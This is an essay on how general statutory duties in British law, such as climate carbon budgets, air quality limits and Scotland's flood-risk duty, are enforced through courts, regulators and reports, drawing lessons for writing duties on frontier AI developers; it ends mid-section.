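# Can general legal duties to reduce risk and to cooperate be enforced? Lessons for AI safety regulation

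## Kinds of statutory duty and the ways they are enforced

A statutory duty is an obligation that an Act of a legislature places on a person, a company or a public body. Some statutory duties specify a task and a date. Others, called general duties, set a broad aim, such as keeping workers safe, and let the duty holder choose the method. Legislators tend to choose a general duty when they know what they want but cannot list the steps to achieve it. They are in roughly this position with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

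Consider two invented duties on such a company:

- The developer must publish a safety plan by 1 March.
- The developer must reduce the risk of catastrophe.

On 2 March anyone with a web browser can check whether the company has published its plan. People might disagree about whether two pages of slogans count as a plan, but a regulator or judge could settle that quickly. There is no date on which compliance with the catastrophe duty could be checked so easily. If the company doubles its security budget and trains a much more capable model in the same year, it is unclear whether the risk has gone down. It is also unclear whether to compare the risk with last year's level, the level without this company, or the level a more careful rival would have reached. A catastrophe would not prove a breach, since unlikely events sometimes happen to careful people, nor would a quiet year prove compliance.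 The sentence that creates the duty also doesn't make anyone responsible for assessing whether the company has met it.

It helps to separate three questions about enforcing a duty: whether anyone can identify a breach, whether anyone can act on it, and whether the remedy changes anything. A duty can do well on one and badly on the others. A missing safety plan is easy to spot, but if the legislature gave nobody the power to respond, no one can enforce the duty to have one. If a court orders the company to publish a plan, the company can comply by publishing one that doesn't change how it builds its models.

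### Seven kinds of duty

Whether anyone can identify a breach depends mostly on how the duty is worded. *A New Sort of Duty?* (Colin Reid, 2012) sorts the duties that British statutes place on ministers and public authorities into seven rough and sometimes overlapping groups. Its main examples come from the *Climate Change (Scotland) Act 2009*, which contains all seven.

An operational duty requires a specific task. Section 57 of the Act required the Scottish Ministers to lay a land use strategy before the Scottish Parliament by 31 March 2011, and a revised one at least every five years. They have continued to do so, and *Scotland's Fourth Land Use Strategy* covers 2026 to 2031. A procedural duty sets out the steps for completing a task. Before laying the strategy, ministers must publish a draft and consult the public, and they must attach a report to the strategy on how they took account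 of the responses. They would still comply if they reported that they had taken no account of the responses.

A relationship duty governs how one authority deals with another, through consultation, reporting, guidance or directions. For instance, the Act requires ministers to give public bodies guidance on their climate duties. It also requires ministers to cooperate with those bodies to help them comply. Reid does not mention cooperation in his classification, but a duty to cooperate with other named bodies seems to fit best in this group.

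A "have regard" duty makes a body take something into account without giving it overriding weight. Scottish public bodies must have regard to the ministers' guidance, so a body that reads it, thinks about it and then does something else has not necessarily broken the law. A purposive duty sets an aim for the use of powers: under section 93, ministers and public bodies must act "in a manner which encourages equal opportunities". An endeavour duty requires steps towards a result without guaranteeing it. Section 75 obliges ministers to ensure, "in so far as reasonably practicable", that any building joining the government estate ranks in the top quarter for energy performance. (In British safety law the similar phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.)

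Reid thought the outcome duty was the new kind. When he wrote, the Scottish Ministers had to ensure that net emissions in 2050 were at least 80% below a baseline. The Act now requires a 100% cut by 2045. The Scottish Government's *Climate change duties* explains that ministers must also ensure that the country keeps within a carbon budget for each five-year period. The budget for 2026 to 2030 is 43% of what five years at the baseline level would have produced, so ministers would be in breach if the total were 44%.

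One of the two marks that set an outcome duty apart from an endeavour duty is the absence of qualifying words. Reid borrows a judge's phrase, "degree of elasticity", for what such words add, and he finds several sources of it. The drafter may include it openly, with "take reasonable steps" or "to such extent as they consider desirable". The goal itself may be imprecise, since nobody can say exactly how many schools are "sufficient". Or a body may have several aims and no instruction on how to balance them. The Scottish carbon budgets avoid the first two sources by stating a number without a qualifier such as "reasonable". Competing duties are harder to rule out, and Reid worries about what happens when two absolute duties conflict.

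The other mark is that the duty requires a result, not just effort. Reid contrasts this with regulations that require British authorities to exercise their functions so as to secure compliance with a European directive. Under that wording, an authority has done nothing wrong if a river fails the directive's standard for reasons outside the authority's powers. A minister who misses a carbon budget cannot use that defence, even though emissions depend on what millions of households and firms do.

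Companies can also have duties of this kind. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) treats the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, as an outcome regime, in which the reason for a failure is in theory irrelevant. Its clearest example is a public body, the Dutch tax authority, which used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

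By Reid's two marks, the invented duty to "reduce the risk of catastrophe" is slightly misleading. It at first reads like an outcome duty because it has no qualifying words and doesn't mention effort, but its goal is as open to interpretation as "sufficient" schools. Reid doubted that outcome duties suit an aim like sustainable development, which has no simple pass/fail test, and reducing catastrophic risk seems at least as poorly suited to them.

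A duty can also be firmer than its wording suggests. Reid points to the Green Energy (Definition and Promotion) Act 2009, which told a minister to "consider" relaxing planning rules for small generators on non-residential land. The Act required this consideration to end in a report to Parliament, which made it an operational duty that anyone could check.

### One duty in seven forms

The table shows the catastrophe duty written in each of Reid's forms. The last column shows what an accuser would have to prove, assuming, as is usual, that the accuser carries the burden of proof.

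| Kind of duty | "The developer must..." | What an accuser has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | publish a plan for reducing the risk of catastrophe by 1 March each year | No plan appeared by 1 March |
| Procedural | obtain and publish an outside assessment of the risk of catastrophe before releasing a model | The company released the model first, or held the assessment back |
| Relationship | report on the risk of catastrophe to the regulator every quarter | A report is missing |
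| "Have regard" | have regard to the risk of catastrophe when deciding whether to release a model | The people who decided gave the risk no real thought |
| Purposive | develop its models in a manner which reduces the risk of catastrophe | The company's conduct did not serve that aim |
| Endeavour | reduce the risk of catastrophe so far as reasonably practicable | The company could reasonably have taken a further precaution and did not |
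| Outcome | ensure that the risk of catastrophe from its models stays below one in a million a year | The risk was one in a million or more, whatever the company did about it |

The published documents and the relevant dates are nearly all the evidence needed to show whether someone has met the operational, procedural and relationship versions of the duty. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on such duties. Reed and colleagues class it as process and standards-based regulation. Developers of general-purpose models must document training and testing, and those whose models pose systemic risks must also evaluate them and report incidents.

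Enforcing the "have regard" version requires internal company evidence, such as minutes and emails. The endeavour version usually requires this too, plus an expert who can name the missing precaution and say what it would have cost. Relying on internal evidence will tend to make companies prefer not to know, because, as Reed and colleagues observe, close monitoring gives a company knowledge that later counts against it, while light monitoring lets it plead ignorance. A drafter who chooses either form probably needs to add a separate duty to keep records.

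An outcome duty looks the strictest but might be the hardest to enforce. It works for greenhouse gases because officials compile an emissions account and ministers must report on it, so a court would not have to measure emissions itself. Reid expects judges to be much more reluctant to enforce an outcome duty that lacks an authoritative monitoring system. No such system exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe. A drafter could instead base the duty on something countable, such as thefts of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). A breach would then be clear, but a company could comply while the risk of catastrophe grew.

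### Who can act on a breach

Once someone has identified a breach, there are five main ways to act on it in Britain, and each is open to different people.

Criminal prosecution is the heaviest form of enforcement, and it can apply even to broad duties. Section 33 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, Britain's main workplace-safety statute, makes it an offence to fail to discharge the general duties in sections 2 to 7. In England and Wales, section 38 lets safety inspectors, two environmental agencies and the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the public prosecution service, bring a case. Anyone else, such as an injured worker or a campaign group, needs the Director's consent. Conviction brings a fine or, for an individual, possibly prison. Because prosecution punishes past breaches, it can reduce future risk only through deterrence.

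Regulators can act earlier, with notices and fines. Mondaq's *The Regulator Health And Safety At Work Act* (2018) describes the usual sequence in workplace safety as letters and advice, then an improvement notice or a prohibition notice, then prosecution in the most serious cases. An improvement notice orders an employer to fix a breach, and a prohibition notice stops a dangerous activity, so both can take effect before anyone gets hurt. Data protection regulators have used similar powers against AI companies. Reed and colleagues report that the Italian authority temporarily prohibited OpenAI's ChatGPT in March 2023 because the chatbot included personal data in its answers without a lawful ground. In May 2022 the British authority served an enforcement notice and a monetary penalty notice on the same day to the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion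 images of faces.

A regulator with these powers also decides how strict the duty is in practice. Regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm which followed the guidance need only fix the failure for the future. They also find it hard to justify a stringent penalty for an isolated lapse, since even good internal controls can only lower a risk. Reed and colleagues conclude that the outcome duties in data protection and UK financial services become something like "due diligence", a standard above reasonable care but some way short of an absolute obligation. Microsoft funded their research, but the argument rests partly on published enforcement policies that anyone can read. If they are right, a legislature that enacts an outcome duty and has a regulator enforce it may end up with a demanding endeavour duty.

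Judicial review, a court case that tests whether a public body acted lawfully, is open to a wider range of people. Individuals and campaign groups can bring a case if they have a sufficient interest in the matter. According to the Institute for Government's *Judicial review*, a court can declare a decision unlawful, quash it, or order the government to do something or stop doing it. This suits operational and procedural duties well, because a judge doesn't need an opinion on land use to decide whether ministers consulted. But a successful challenge may not change the outcome, because according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, a public body may be able to make the same decision again, so long as it does so lawfully. Reid lists further obstacles to using judicial review on outcome duties, including that no breach exists until the target date arrives.

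A breach of statutory duty does not automatically give people who have suffered a loss the right to sue for damages. Section 47 of the Health and Safety at Work Act rules out such claims for the same general duties whose breach is a crime under section 33. An injured employee sues in negligence instead, which does not depend on the Act. *Health and safety law*, a guide by the trade union Bectu, notes that an employer can face both a prosecution and a negligence claim over the same injury. Neither kind of claim for damages would do much to enforce a duty to prevent catastrophe. The British judge Lord Sales (2025) described tort law, which includes negligence, as primarily backward-looking because it assigns liability for events that have already occurred. He thought regulatory legislation could be more forward-looking. A claimant must also be able to trace a loss to the breach, which Reid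 considers impossible for a missed emissions target.

The remaining method is reporting to a legislature or an auditor, which Reid considers the primary means of enforcing the climate targets. Under section 42 of the Scottish Act, ministers who miss a target must explain why in a statement to the Parliament, give evidence to its committees if invited, and have regard to any resolution it passes. For other public bodies, ministers may appoint a monitoring body with the power to demand documents, much as an auditor would. If an investigation finds that a public body is failing in its climate duties, the consequence set out in the Act is that ministers can provide for the body to report on what it intends to do.

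A legislature can also make reporting the only way to enforce a duty. The Fiscal Responsibility Act 2010 required the Treasury to ensure that public borrowing, as a share of national income, at least halved between the financial years ending in 2010 and 2014. A breach would have been obvious, but the Act made reports to Parliament the only means of holding the Treasury to account. The next government repealed the Act.

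Reid still thinks the legal form of a target matters when no court is likely to enforce it, because it obliges officials across government to treat the target as relevant to their decisions and gives the target extra weight in arguments over money. This is plausible, though hard to test from outside government. A government under pressure to meet a target can also change the target. The Scottish Government replaced its emissions targets with the present carbon budgets after its advisers reported that the 2030 target was out of reach.

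### Duties on public bodies and duties on companies

Reid's classification describes duties on public authorities, and some of it changes when the duty falls on a company. "Have regard" and purposive duties attach to the functions that a legislature gave a public authority. A company has no such functions, so the "have regard" row of the table had to name an activity for the duty to attach to, in this case deciding whether to release a model.

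Criminal law often bears harder on companies than on government departments. The Health and Safety at Work Act applies to departments and their agencies, which are legally part of the Crown, but section 48 exempts the Crown from the provisions on notices and offences. A private firm that exposed its staff to danger could be prosecuted, while a department that did the same could not, although individual civil servants can be. Instead, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, uses a procedure called Crown censure. According to HSE's *Enforcement against Crown bodies*, the regulator asks whether the evidence would have offered a realistic prospect of conviction, sends it to the department, and holds a hearing at which a senior inspector presides and nobody calls witnesses. If the department accepts the finding, HSE notifies its headquarters, which informs the minister,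 and the censure goes on the public record. Cabinet Office guidance now governs the details, according to HSE's *Enforcement procedures for crown bodies*.

By contrast, the English court rules define judicial review by the exercise of a public function, whoever performs it, as the law firm Ashurst points out. Regulating AI companies would count as a public function, but training and selling an AI model ordinarily would not. People who thought a regulator was ignoring a developer's breach could therefore seek judicial review of the regulator's inaction, but not of the developer's conduct.

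This matters a good deal for softer duties, such as a duty to "have regard" to something. If a minister fails to do so, a claimant can seek judicial review even if the Act never mentions enforcement. There is almost no equivalent default for companies, so an Act that imposed a "have regard" duty on a frontier developer would also need to create an offence, give a regulator powers over the company, or let other people sue.

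## Duties on governments to meet a target

Section 1 of the Climate Change Act 2008 may be the purest outcome duty in British law, because it contains no exceptions and does not limit the duty to what is reasonable or practicable. It requires the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of energy and climate policy, to "ensure" that the net UK carbon account for 2050 is at least 100% below the 1990 baseline. The account is greenhouse gas emissions minus what forests and other land uses remove, adjusted for trading in emissions permits. The original target was a cut of 80%, which a ministerial order raised in 2019.

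Section 4 adds an outcome duty with earlier deadlines. The minister must set five-year carbon budgets, like Scotland's, and ensure that the carbon account does not exceed them. The sixth budget, for 2033 to 2037, allows 965 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 78% below the 1990 level. Other sections support these two duties with tasks that are easier to check, as Mr Justice Holgate explained in the High Court case *Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth, Good Law Project v Secretary of State* (2022). Section 13 requires the minister to prepare policies that he or she considers will enable the country to meet the budgets, and section 14 requires the minister to set out those policies in a report to Parliament. The Climate Change Committee, an independent expert body, tells Parliament each year whether the country is likely to meet the budgets and the 2050 target, and the minister must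 reply.

If emissions exceed a budget, the minister must explain to Parliament why, and then report on policies to make up for the excess in later periods. If the country misses the 2050 target, the minister must explain that too. The Act sets no penalty for either failure.

### What "ensure" commits a minister to

Lawyers disagreed about section 1 before it became law. Christopher Forsyth, a professor of public law, told the parliamentary committee examining the draft bill that a target is something one aims at, and that "no one can guarantee a bull's eye". In his view, the section requires at most the minister's best endeavours, so missing the target would not necessarily be a breach. The commentary on the Act in Westlaw, a legal database, similarly argued that the duty has to mean taking reasonable steps, because emissions depend partly on things no minister controls.

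Reid, who quotes both, thinks this gives too little weight to the drafting. British environmental statutes often use phrases such as "take reasonable steps", so Parliament knew how to write a duty to try and chose not to. There was also a precedent for taking wording that requires a result literally. When the UK failed to bring its beaches up to the standard in an EU directive on bathing water, it offered several excuses. The European Court of Justice held in 1993 that the directive required results, and that the only acceptable excuses were the exceptions written into it.

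He also argues that an absolute duty may suit judges better than a softer one, although people often assume they would avoid it because it is so demanding. A judge only has to check a number to decide whether the country met its target, but deciding whether a minister had used best endeavours might involve considering whether the government should have spent more on insulation or taxed flights more heavily.

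Later cases lean towards Reid's reading. In the High Court's *Friends of the Earth & Ors v Secretary of State for Environment* (2024), Mr Justice Chamberlain called section 1 "legally unusual" and described the duties to meet the carbon targets as "hard-edged". The government's own barrister argued that the carbon budgets bound the minister, unlike the softer objectives in dispute. But neither had to say what happens if a target is missed, because the country has met every carbon budget that has ended so far, so a minister who missed one could still rely on Forsyth's reading.

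### Obstacles to enforcing a target in court

Even if a court accepted that missing the target was a breach, a claimant would still face other obstacles, which Reid works through. The first is standing, the right to bring the case. This is rarely a problem for campaign groups in England. Scottish courts used to be stricter, but in 2011 the Supreme Court told them to ask whether a claimant was directly affected or had a sufficient interest, rather than whether the claimant held a legal title to sue.

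Parliament can also expressly exclude the courts, as it did with the borrowing targets in the Fiscal Responsibility Act. An Irish climate bill that fell in 2011 would have done the same. The British climate statutes contain no such clause, which Reid takes as a sign that Parliament expected the courts to have some role.

A more serious obstacle is the rule that courts can refuse judicial review when the claimant has another remedy. The Act's reporting procedures might count as one, and judges have since seemed to differ on how much those procedures displace the courts. In a 2021 case brought by the campaign group Plan B Earth, a judge said that the Committee's criticisms of the government showed the Act working as Parliament intended. Mr Justice Chamberlain later quoted that judgment at length. But in 2022 Mr Justice Holgate wrote in the High Court that a minister's accountability to Parliament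 does not make the minister immune from legal accountability to the courts. The 2021 and 2022 cases were both about whether plans were adequate, so a judge could still decide that Parliament meant an explanation and a catch-up plan to be the whole remedy for a missed budget.

Timing may be the worst problem. The minister's final statement on 2050 is not due until 31 May 2052. A judge could call a claim premature in 2045, because the government might yet succeed, however unlikely that looked, and futile in 2053, because it would be too late to cut 2050's emissions. The Child Poverty Act 2010 dealt with the second problem by keeping its targets in force after the target year, but the climate duty applies only to 2050.

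Judges also decline to rule on some questions because they regard them as political, especially questions about how to divide public money. Reid thinks an outcome duty partly removes this obstacle, known as non-justiciability, because Parliament has already chosen the priority. Under section 18, the figures in the minister's final statement also determine whether the country has kept within a carbon budget.

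The remaining obstacle is that the court could order little of use. It could declare that the minister had missed the target, but the official figures would already show that. An order to meet the target would only repeat the statute. Anything more useful would mean choosing policies, and the absolute wording had seemed attractive because it spared judges that choice. Reid calls it "something of a paradox" that the features that make a breach easy to judge also leave the court with little to do about it.

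English courts can also withhold a remedy. A judge said in 1987 that they would not normally grant one against an authority that "is doing all that it sensibly can" to meet an unqualified duty. So a minister who failed to persuade the court that "ensure" requires only best endeavours could make nearly the same argument against a remedy.

### What claimants have won

No British court has yet ruled on a missed carbon target, so the best evidence comes from British cases about similar duties. The earliest concerned the Warm Homes and Energy Conservation Act 2000, which required the government to publish a strategy for ensuring that, "as far as reasonably practicable", people did not live in fuel poverty, meaning that they could not afford to heat their homes. Ministers published a strategy with target dates and then fell behind. The environmental campaign group Friends of the Earth took them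 to court, and the Court of Appeal dismissed its case in 2009.

According to Reid, the court held that the Act required ministers to have a strategy and try to meet its targets, but not to succeed. In judging what was practicable, ministers could take the department's existing resources as given. The judges thought it would be "constitutionally startling" for a court to give fuel poverty priority over other public spending, but suggested that Parliament could require this in "clear and unambiguous language". Reid believes the climate duties are written in such language. The fuel poverty case is therefore strong evidence about endeavour duties, but it doesn't settle how a court would treat section 1.

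The air quality litigation tested a much stricter duty. An EU directive required member states to keep nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that comes largely from diesel vehicles, below a limit from 2010. A state that exceeded the limit had to produce a plan that would keep the period of excess "as short as possible". In 2010, 40 of the UK's 43 air quality zones were over the limit, and in its plans the government did not expect London to comply until 2025.

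ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, sued. The lower courts refused to grant a remedy, partly because the European Commission could bring its own case against the UK, which is another form of the alternative-remedy obstacle. But in 2013 the Supreme Court declared that the UK was in breach of the limit, as ministers had admitted. In April 2015, after the European Court had confirmed that national courts must act in such cases, the Supreme Court ordered the government to produce new plans by the end of that year.

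The court's order concerned the government's plan and set no date for achieving clean air, even though the duty to provide it was absolute and the breach was undisputed. ClientEarth had to return to the High Court, which found the next plan unlawful in 2016 and its successor partly unlawful in 2018. EU law also required national courts to provide an effective remedy. The Climate Change Act has no equivalent requirement, so a claimant over a missed carbon budget would probably start from a weaker position than ClientEarth did.

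#### The carbon budget plans

The main litigation under the Climate Change Act has also been about plans. In October 2021 the government published its Net Zero Strategy, the report that section 14 required after the sixth carbon budget was set. Officials had estimated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the necessary cuts if the government carried them all out in full. They advised the minister that other measures would cover the rest. The campaign groups Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged both the report and the minister's approval of the policies.

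The High Court rejected their most ambitious argument, that the minister could not lawfully approve a package unless its quantified policies added up to 100% of the target. The court reasoned that predictions about 2037 involve judgement even when expressed as numbers, and that nothing in the Act required the quantified policies alone to meet the target.

The claimants won because the minister had been given too little information. His department had estimated the contribution of individual policies, but his briefing gave only national and sectoral totals and did not identify which measures would fill the 5% gap. Mr Justice Holgate held that the minister could not rationally judge the risk of failure without this information, and that the law assigned that judgement to him, not his officials. The report to Parliament was unlawful for similar reasons, since it omitted both the effects of individual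 policies and the gap. The High Court's summary of *Friends of the Earth Limited v Secretary of State for Business* (2022) explains that Parliament needs such a report to hold the minister to account, and that the public needs it to understand how the government means to meet the targets.

The remedy bears on Reid's paradox. The government argued that an order to produce a lawful report would merely duplicate the statute. In the High Court's *Order* (2022), the judge answered that ministers had breached the duty and that an order would ensure compliance. He also set a fixed deadline, which the statute lacked. Friends of the Earth supported 12 months and the other groups wanted four. He chose just over eight, ending on 31 March 2023. Ministers announced that they would drop their appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *R (oao Friends of the Earth) v. Secretary of State for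 Business*.

The government published the replacement, the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan, on the last permitted day, and the same three groups challenged that as well. The High Court's *Friends of the Earth and Ors v SSDESNZ* (2024) records that existing policies would lead to emissions of 1,958 million tonnes in the sixth budget period, so the minister needed further policies that would save 993 million. A chart in an early briefing showed how confident officials were in the planned savings. They rated just over half of the required savings as medium confidence or better, and the rest as "low" or "very low". According to the accompanying text, the savings would be sufficient if the government delivered all its planned policies in full.

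The law firm Linklaters reports that the court found the minister's decision on the plan irrational because he had assumed its policies would be delivered in full, which the evidence did not justify. If he had not assumed this, he would have had too little information to know which policies might fall short. The court required a new plan within 12 months, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court finds the UK’s Carbon Budget Delivery Plan Unlawful* (2024). The next government published one in October 2025, after an extension.

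The 2024 ruling went slightly further than the 2022 one. In 2022 the court found that the minister had lacked information, which a longer briefing could have supplied. In 2024 it also examined whether the minister could reasonably believe that the plan would work, which is closer to reviewing the result. The minister could still choose different policies, even bad ones, as long as he had a rational basis for thinking they would be enough to meet the target.

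#### The adaptation programme

The same Act treats adaptation, which means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of climate change, differently. Section 58 requires the government to lay a programme before Parliament every five years or so that sets out its "objectives", policies for meeting them and a timetable for introducing those policies. The objectives must address the risks in the latest official assessment, which listed 61 risks and opportunities. The third programme, published in July 2023, contained "risk reduction goals" such as "Improve the nation's resilience to future flood and coastal erosion risks".

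Friends of the Earth and two individuals challenged it. Kevin Jordan lost his home on the Norfolk coast in December 2023, when the council demolished it because of erosion. Doug Paulley uses a wheelchair, lives in a care home and has health conditions that make extreme heat dangerous for him. They argued that an objective had to be specific and measurable, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the government had met it.

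Mr Justice Chamberlain rejected this argument in the High Court. He said that someone worried about heart disease might aim to run 5 km in under 25 minutes or simply to get fitter, and that both are objectives in ordinary English. The Climate Change Committee had concluded that the programme "falls far short of what is needed" and lacked measurable goals. But Parliament had given the Committee the job of evaluating the programme, so the judge considered only whether the government had made a legal error.

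The claimants also relied on the 2022 carbon ruling to argue that the minister should have considered the risk that each policy would fail. The judge replied that the reasoning in that ruling depended on the precise carbon targets. For adaptation, the minister only had to consider the risk of failure to a rational extent, which the judge called a "low hurdle". He added that a minister who chose specific, quantifiable objectives would have to pay as much attention to that risk as the carbon duties require. Governments therefore have an incentive to set vague objectives, which make their programmes easier to defend in court. A law that told AI developers to set their own objectives for reducing risk, without saying how specific those objectives must be, would give them the same incentive.

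The claimants did prove one breach. Equality law required the minister to consider personally how the programme would affect groups such as disabled people, but he had only been told that no department had raised a problem. After the claimants sued, the government carried out a proper assessment and left the programme unchanged. A statute requires judges to refuse a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been the same without the breach, so the claimants received none. The court also rejected their human rights claim, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

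The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal, according to Burges Salmon's *The UK Adaptation Plan Challenge heads for the European Court* (2025). The claimants applied to the European Court of Human Rights in July 2025, and the case was still pending a year later, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Adaptation and Victim Status in ECtHR Climate Litigation* (2026). Jordan and Paulley will first have to show that they count as victims, and that court has set an "especially high" threshold for this.

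Ministers have a separate duty to have due regard to a statement of environmental principles. In July 2025 the Court of Appeal confirmed that a later assessment cannot rectify an earlier failure to meet that duty, according to the Office for Environmental Protection's *OEP notes Court of Appeal decision on application of the EPPS*. Doing the work late may still remove the remedy, however, as the adaptation claimants found.

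The table separates complaints that the government had missed a required result from complaints about its plans and procedures.

| Case | Duty in dispute | Claim about the result | Claim about the plan or procedure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel poverty, 2009 | Try to end fuel poverty "as far as reasonably practicable" | Lost | Not the main issue, as a strategy existed | None |
| Air quality, 2013 and 2015 | Ensure that pollution stays below a limit, and plan to end any excess quickly | Won, on an admitted breach | Won | Declaration, then new plans by the end of 2015 |
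| Carbon budgets, 2022 | Prepare policies that will enable the country to meet the budgets, and report on them | None made | Won in part | Declarations, and a new report in just over eight months |
| Carbon budgets, 2024 | The same | None made | Won in part | New plan within 12 months |
| Adaptation, 2024 | Publish "objectives" and policies for meeting them | None under the Climate Change Act | Lost, apart from the equality breach | None |

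Planning duties avoid most of the obstacles on Reid's list. The breach in the first carbon case occurred in October 2021, more than 16 years before the end of the budget period it concerned, so the claimants did not have to wait to see whether emissions exceeded the budget. The judge could order the minister to produce a document by a set date without choosing the policies in it. But the carbon plans were open to challenge largely because they had to meet a fixed numerical target. The adaptation programme was also a statutory plan, but it had no such target, so the claimants had very little to hold the government to.

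### Changing the target

A government that expects to miss a target can also ask the legislature to remove it. The Child Poverty Act 2010 placed an outcome duty on ministers to ensure that the country met four targets in the financial year beginning April 2020. The best known target was for fewer than 10% of children to live in households with less than 60% of the median income. By 2014 the government's own advisory commission was warning that ministers would miss the targets.

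Parliament repealed the income targets in 2016, four years before the target year began. Ministers now have to report instead on children in workless households and on how well pupils do at school. The government argued that the targets had encouraged ministers to move families from just below an arbitrary line to just above it, without changing their lives much. This is a reasonable objection to the measure, but it is less persuasive because the government was not on course to meet the targets.

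Scotland made a narrower change to its climate targets. Its legislation had required a 75% cut in emissions by 2030 and set a target for every year. Ministers had missed eight of the previous 12 annual targets when the Climate Change Committee said in March 2024 that the 2030 goal was no longer credible. That November, the Scottish Parliament replaced the annual and 2030 targets with carbon budgets but kept the 2045 goal.

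Reid had predicted that putting a target in a statute would make it harder to abandon, because changing the law takes effort and draws attention. Events in Scotland give this some support. The Scottish Greens, then part of the government, responded to the announcement by calling a vote of their members on whether to stay in it. The First Minister ended the partnership before they could vote and resigned within days. The two parties had other disputes, but dropping the target clearly damaged the government politically, even though the statute didn't save the target. Reid also foresaw that a prominent statutory target might attract more demands for repeal than a commitment spread across dozens of policies. In October 2025 the leader of the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act itself.

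The Act makes smaller changes difficult. The High Court explained that ministers can amend a carbon budget only if there have been significant changes since they set it. They must consult the Committee, publish reasons if they depart from its advice, and win a vote in Parliament. They cannot amend a budget after its period ends, although they can borrow up to 1% from the next one. These rules limit what a minister can do without new legislation, but no Parliament can stop a later one from repealing its Acts. Some people would consider that a good thing, and Reid reports the argument that it is undemocratic for one generation to fix the priorities of the next. That argument applies to any outcome duty with a distant date.

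### Influence without a court order

The usual reply is that litigation was never the purpose of these duties. Lord Rooker, a minister who helped take the climate bill through Parliament, said the government was "trying to change institutional behaviour through a change in the law". Reid expects any such duty to count in arguments within government, and thinks an outcome duty carries more weight there than a softer one.

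Disclosures in the second carbon case give a rare view of this happening. The High Court quoted instructions that officials sent to departments in early 2023. Departments had to rate their confidence in each policy, explain what might stop it and, where confidence was low, provide a dated plan for putting it right. They were also told to prefer policies whose effects they could quantify, because relying on the others "carries increased legal risk". The duty did change how officials worked, but they were responding to a case the government had just lost, so this is poor evidence that a duty would have the same influence if nobody could sue.

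The UK's record on emissions doesn't show whether statutory targets work either. The country beat its second carbon budget by 384 million tonnes, about 14% of the total allowed. With a margin that large, the budget probably put little pressure on the government, and the recession that began in 2008 had cut emissions anyway. In the fuel poverty case, by contrast, ministers fell behind despite having a statutory duty.

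Wales offers a clearer test, because its legislature chose a general duty and relied mostly on officials rather than judges to enforce it. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to carry out sustainable development. Each body must set objectives that maximise its contribution to seven broad goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The Auditor General examines how bodies set and pursue their objectives. A Future Generations Commissioner can review a body's conduct and make recommendations, which the body must normally follow or give a good reason for rejecting. The Commissioner cannot fine anyone or overturn a decision.

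Campaigners relied on the Act in 2019 to challenge the closure of a school in the Afan Valley. The High Court judge refused permission for the case to proceed, viewing the duty as deliberately vague and aspirational and judicial review as the wrong way to enforce it. A Welsh claimant therefore has a weaker legal basis for a claim than the carbon claimants had, and any effect the Act has must come mainly through persuasion.

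The Act's supporters often point to the M4 relief road, a motorway planned around Newport. The Commissioner opposed it, and in June 2019 the First Minister refused to build it, against a planning inspector's recommendation. He said that the Welsh Government could not afford the road, and that he would have rejected it for its environmental effects even if the money had been available. The Act was meant to encourage that kind of environmental reasoning, but the lack of money would have stopped the road even without the Act.

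## The duty to reduce flood risk

Public bodies in Scotland have a general duty to reduce flood risk. Because it is a duty to reduce a risk, it is closer to the invented catastrophe duty than anything in climate law. Section 1 of the *Flood Risk Management (Scotland) Act 2009* applies to the Scottish Ministers, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) and a group of "responsible authorities", mainly local councils and Scottish Water, the publicly owned water company. When these bodies carry out their legal functions on flooding, they must do so "with a view to reducing overall flood risk". They must also cooperate with each other, "so far as practicable", to coordinate their work. The section sets no penalty and makes no one responsible for enforcing it.

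### What each phrase takes away

The Act requires less than Highland Council's description of this duty suggests. The council calls it a duty "to reduce overall flood risk within our geographical area", which would be close to an outcome duty.

The duty covers only how a body exercises its flood risk related functions, which the Act lists. Functions under other statutes count only if ministers have added them by order, so a council could raise flood risk through a decision under another statute without breaching section 1.

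"With a view to" makes this a purposive duty in Reid's classification, so a body must aim to reduce flood risk but doesn't have to succeed. The same sentence of the Act uses firmer wording for preparing flood assessments, maps and plans, which the bodies must do "so as to secure compliance" with the EU's floods directive. The drafter could have used "so as to" for reducing flood risk as well.

The Act sets no amount, baseline or date for reducing flood risk. It defines flood risk as the combination of the probability of a flood and its potential adverse consequences for human health, the environment, cultural heritage and economic activity, but gives no formula for combining them. Two officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether a scheme that protects a medieval church but exposes some shops to more flooding has reduced the risk.

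The word "overall" matters most to individual households. Suppose an embankment cuts the yearly chance of flooding from 2% to 0.5% for each of 100 houses in a town, but diverts water towards one farmhouse, raising that farmhouse's chance from 1% to 10%. The expected number of flooded homes falls from 2.01 a year to 0.6. If the damage to each home would be similar, overall risk has fallen by about 70%, so the council has met its duty under section 1 even though the farmhouse's risk has risen tenfold.

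According to *When the levee breaks* (McFarlane, 2024), a note from the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, most flood schemes are designed to divert water from built-up areas to less built-up ones, including farmland.

Section 1 also requires the bodies to have regard to the social, environmental and economic impact of what they do, and to promote sustainable flood risk management. A council that rejects an expensive flood wall can cite these provisions as well as its budget.

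The cooperation clause has its own qualifier, "so far as practicable". In its explanatory notes to the Act, the Scottish Government justifies this as leaving bodies free to act alone where that is sensible, as in an emergency. But the wording is broad enough that a council with no flood engineer to spare could also argue that joint work was not practicable, and in the fuel poverty case the Court of Appeal let ministers take existing resources as given when they judged what was practicable.

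### Duties with dates, and a power to build

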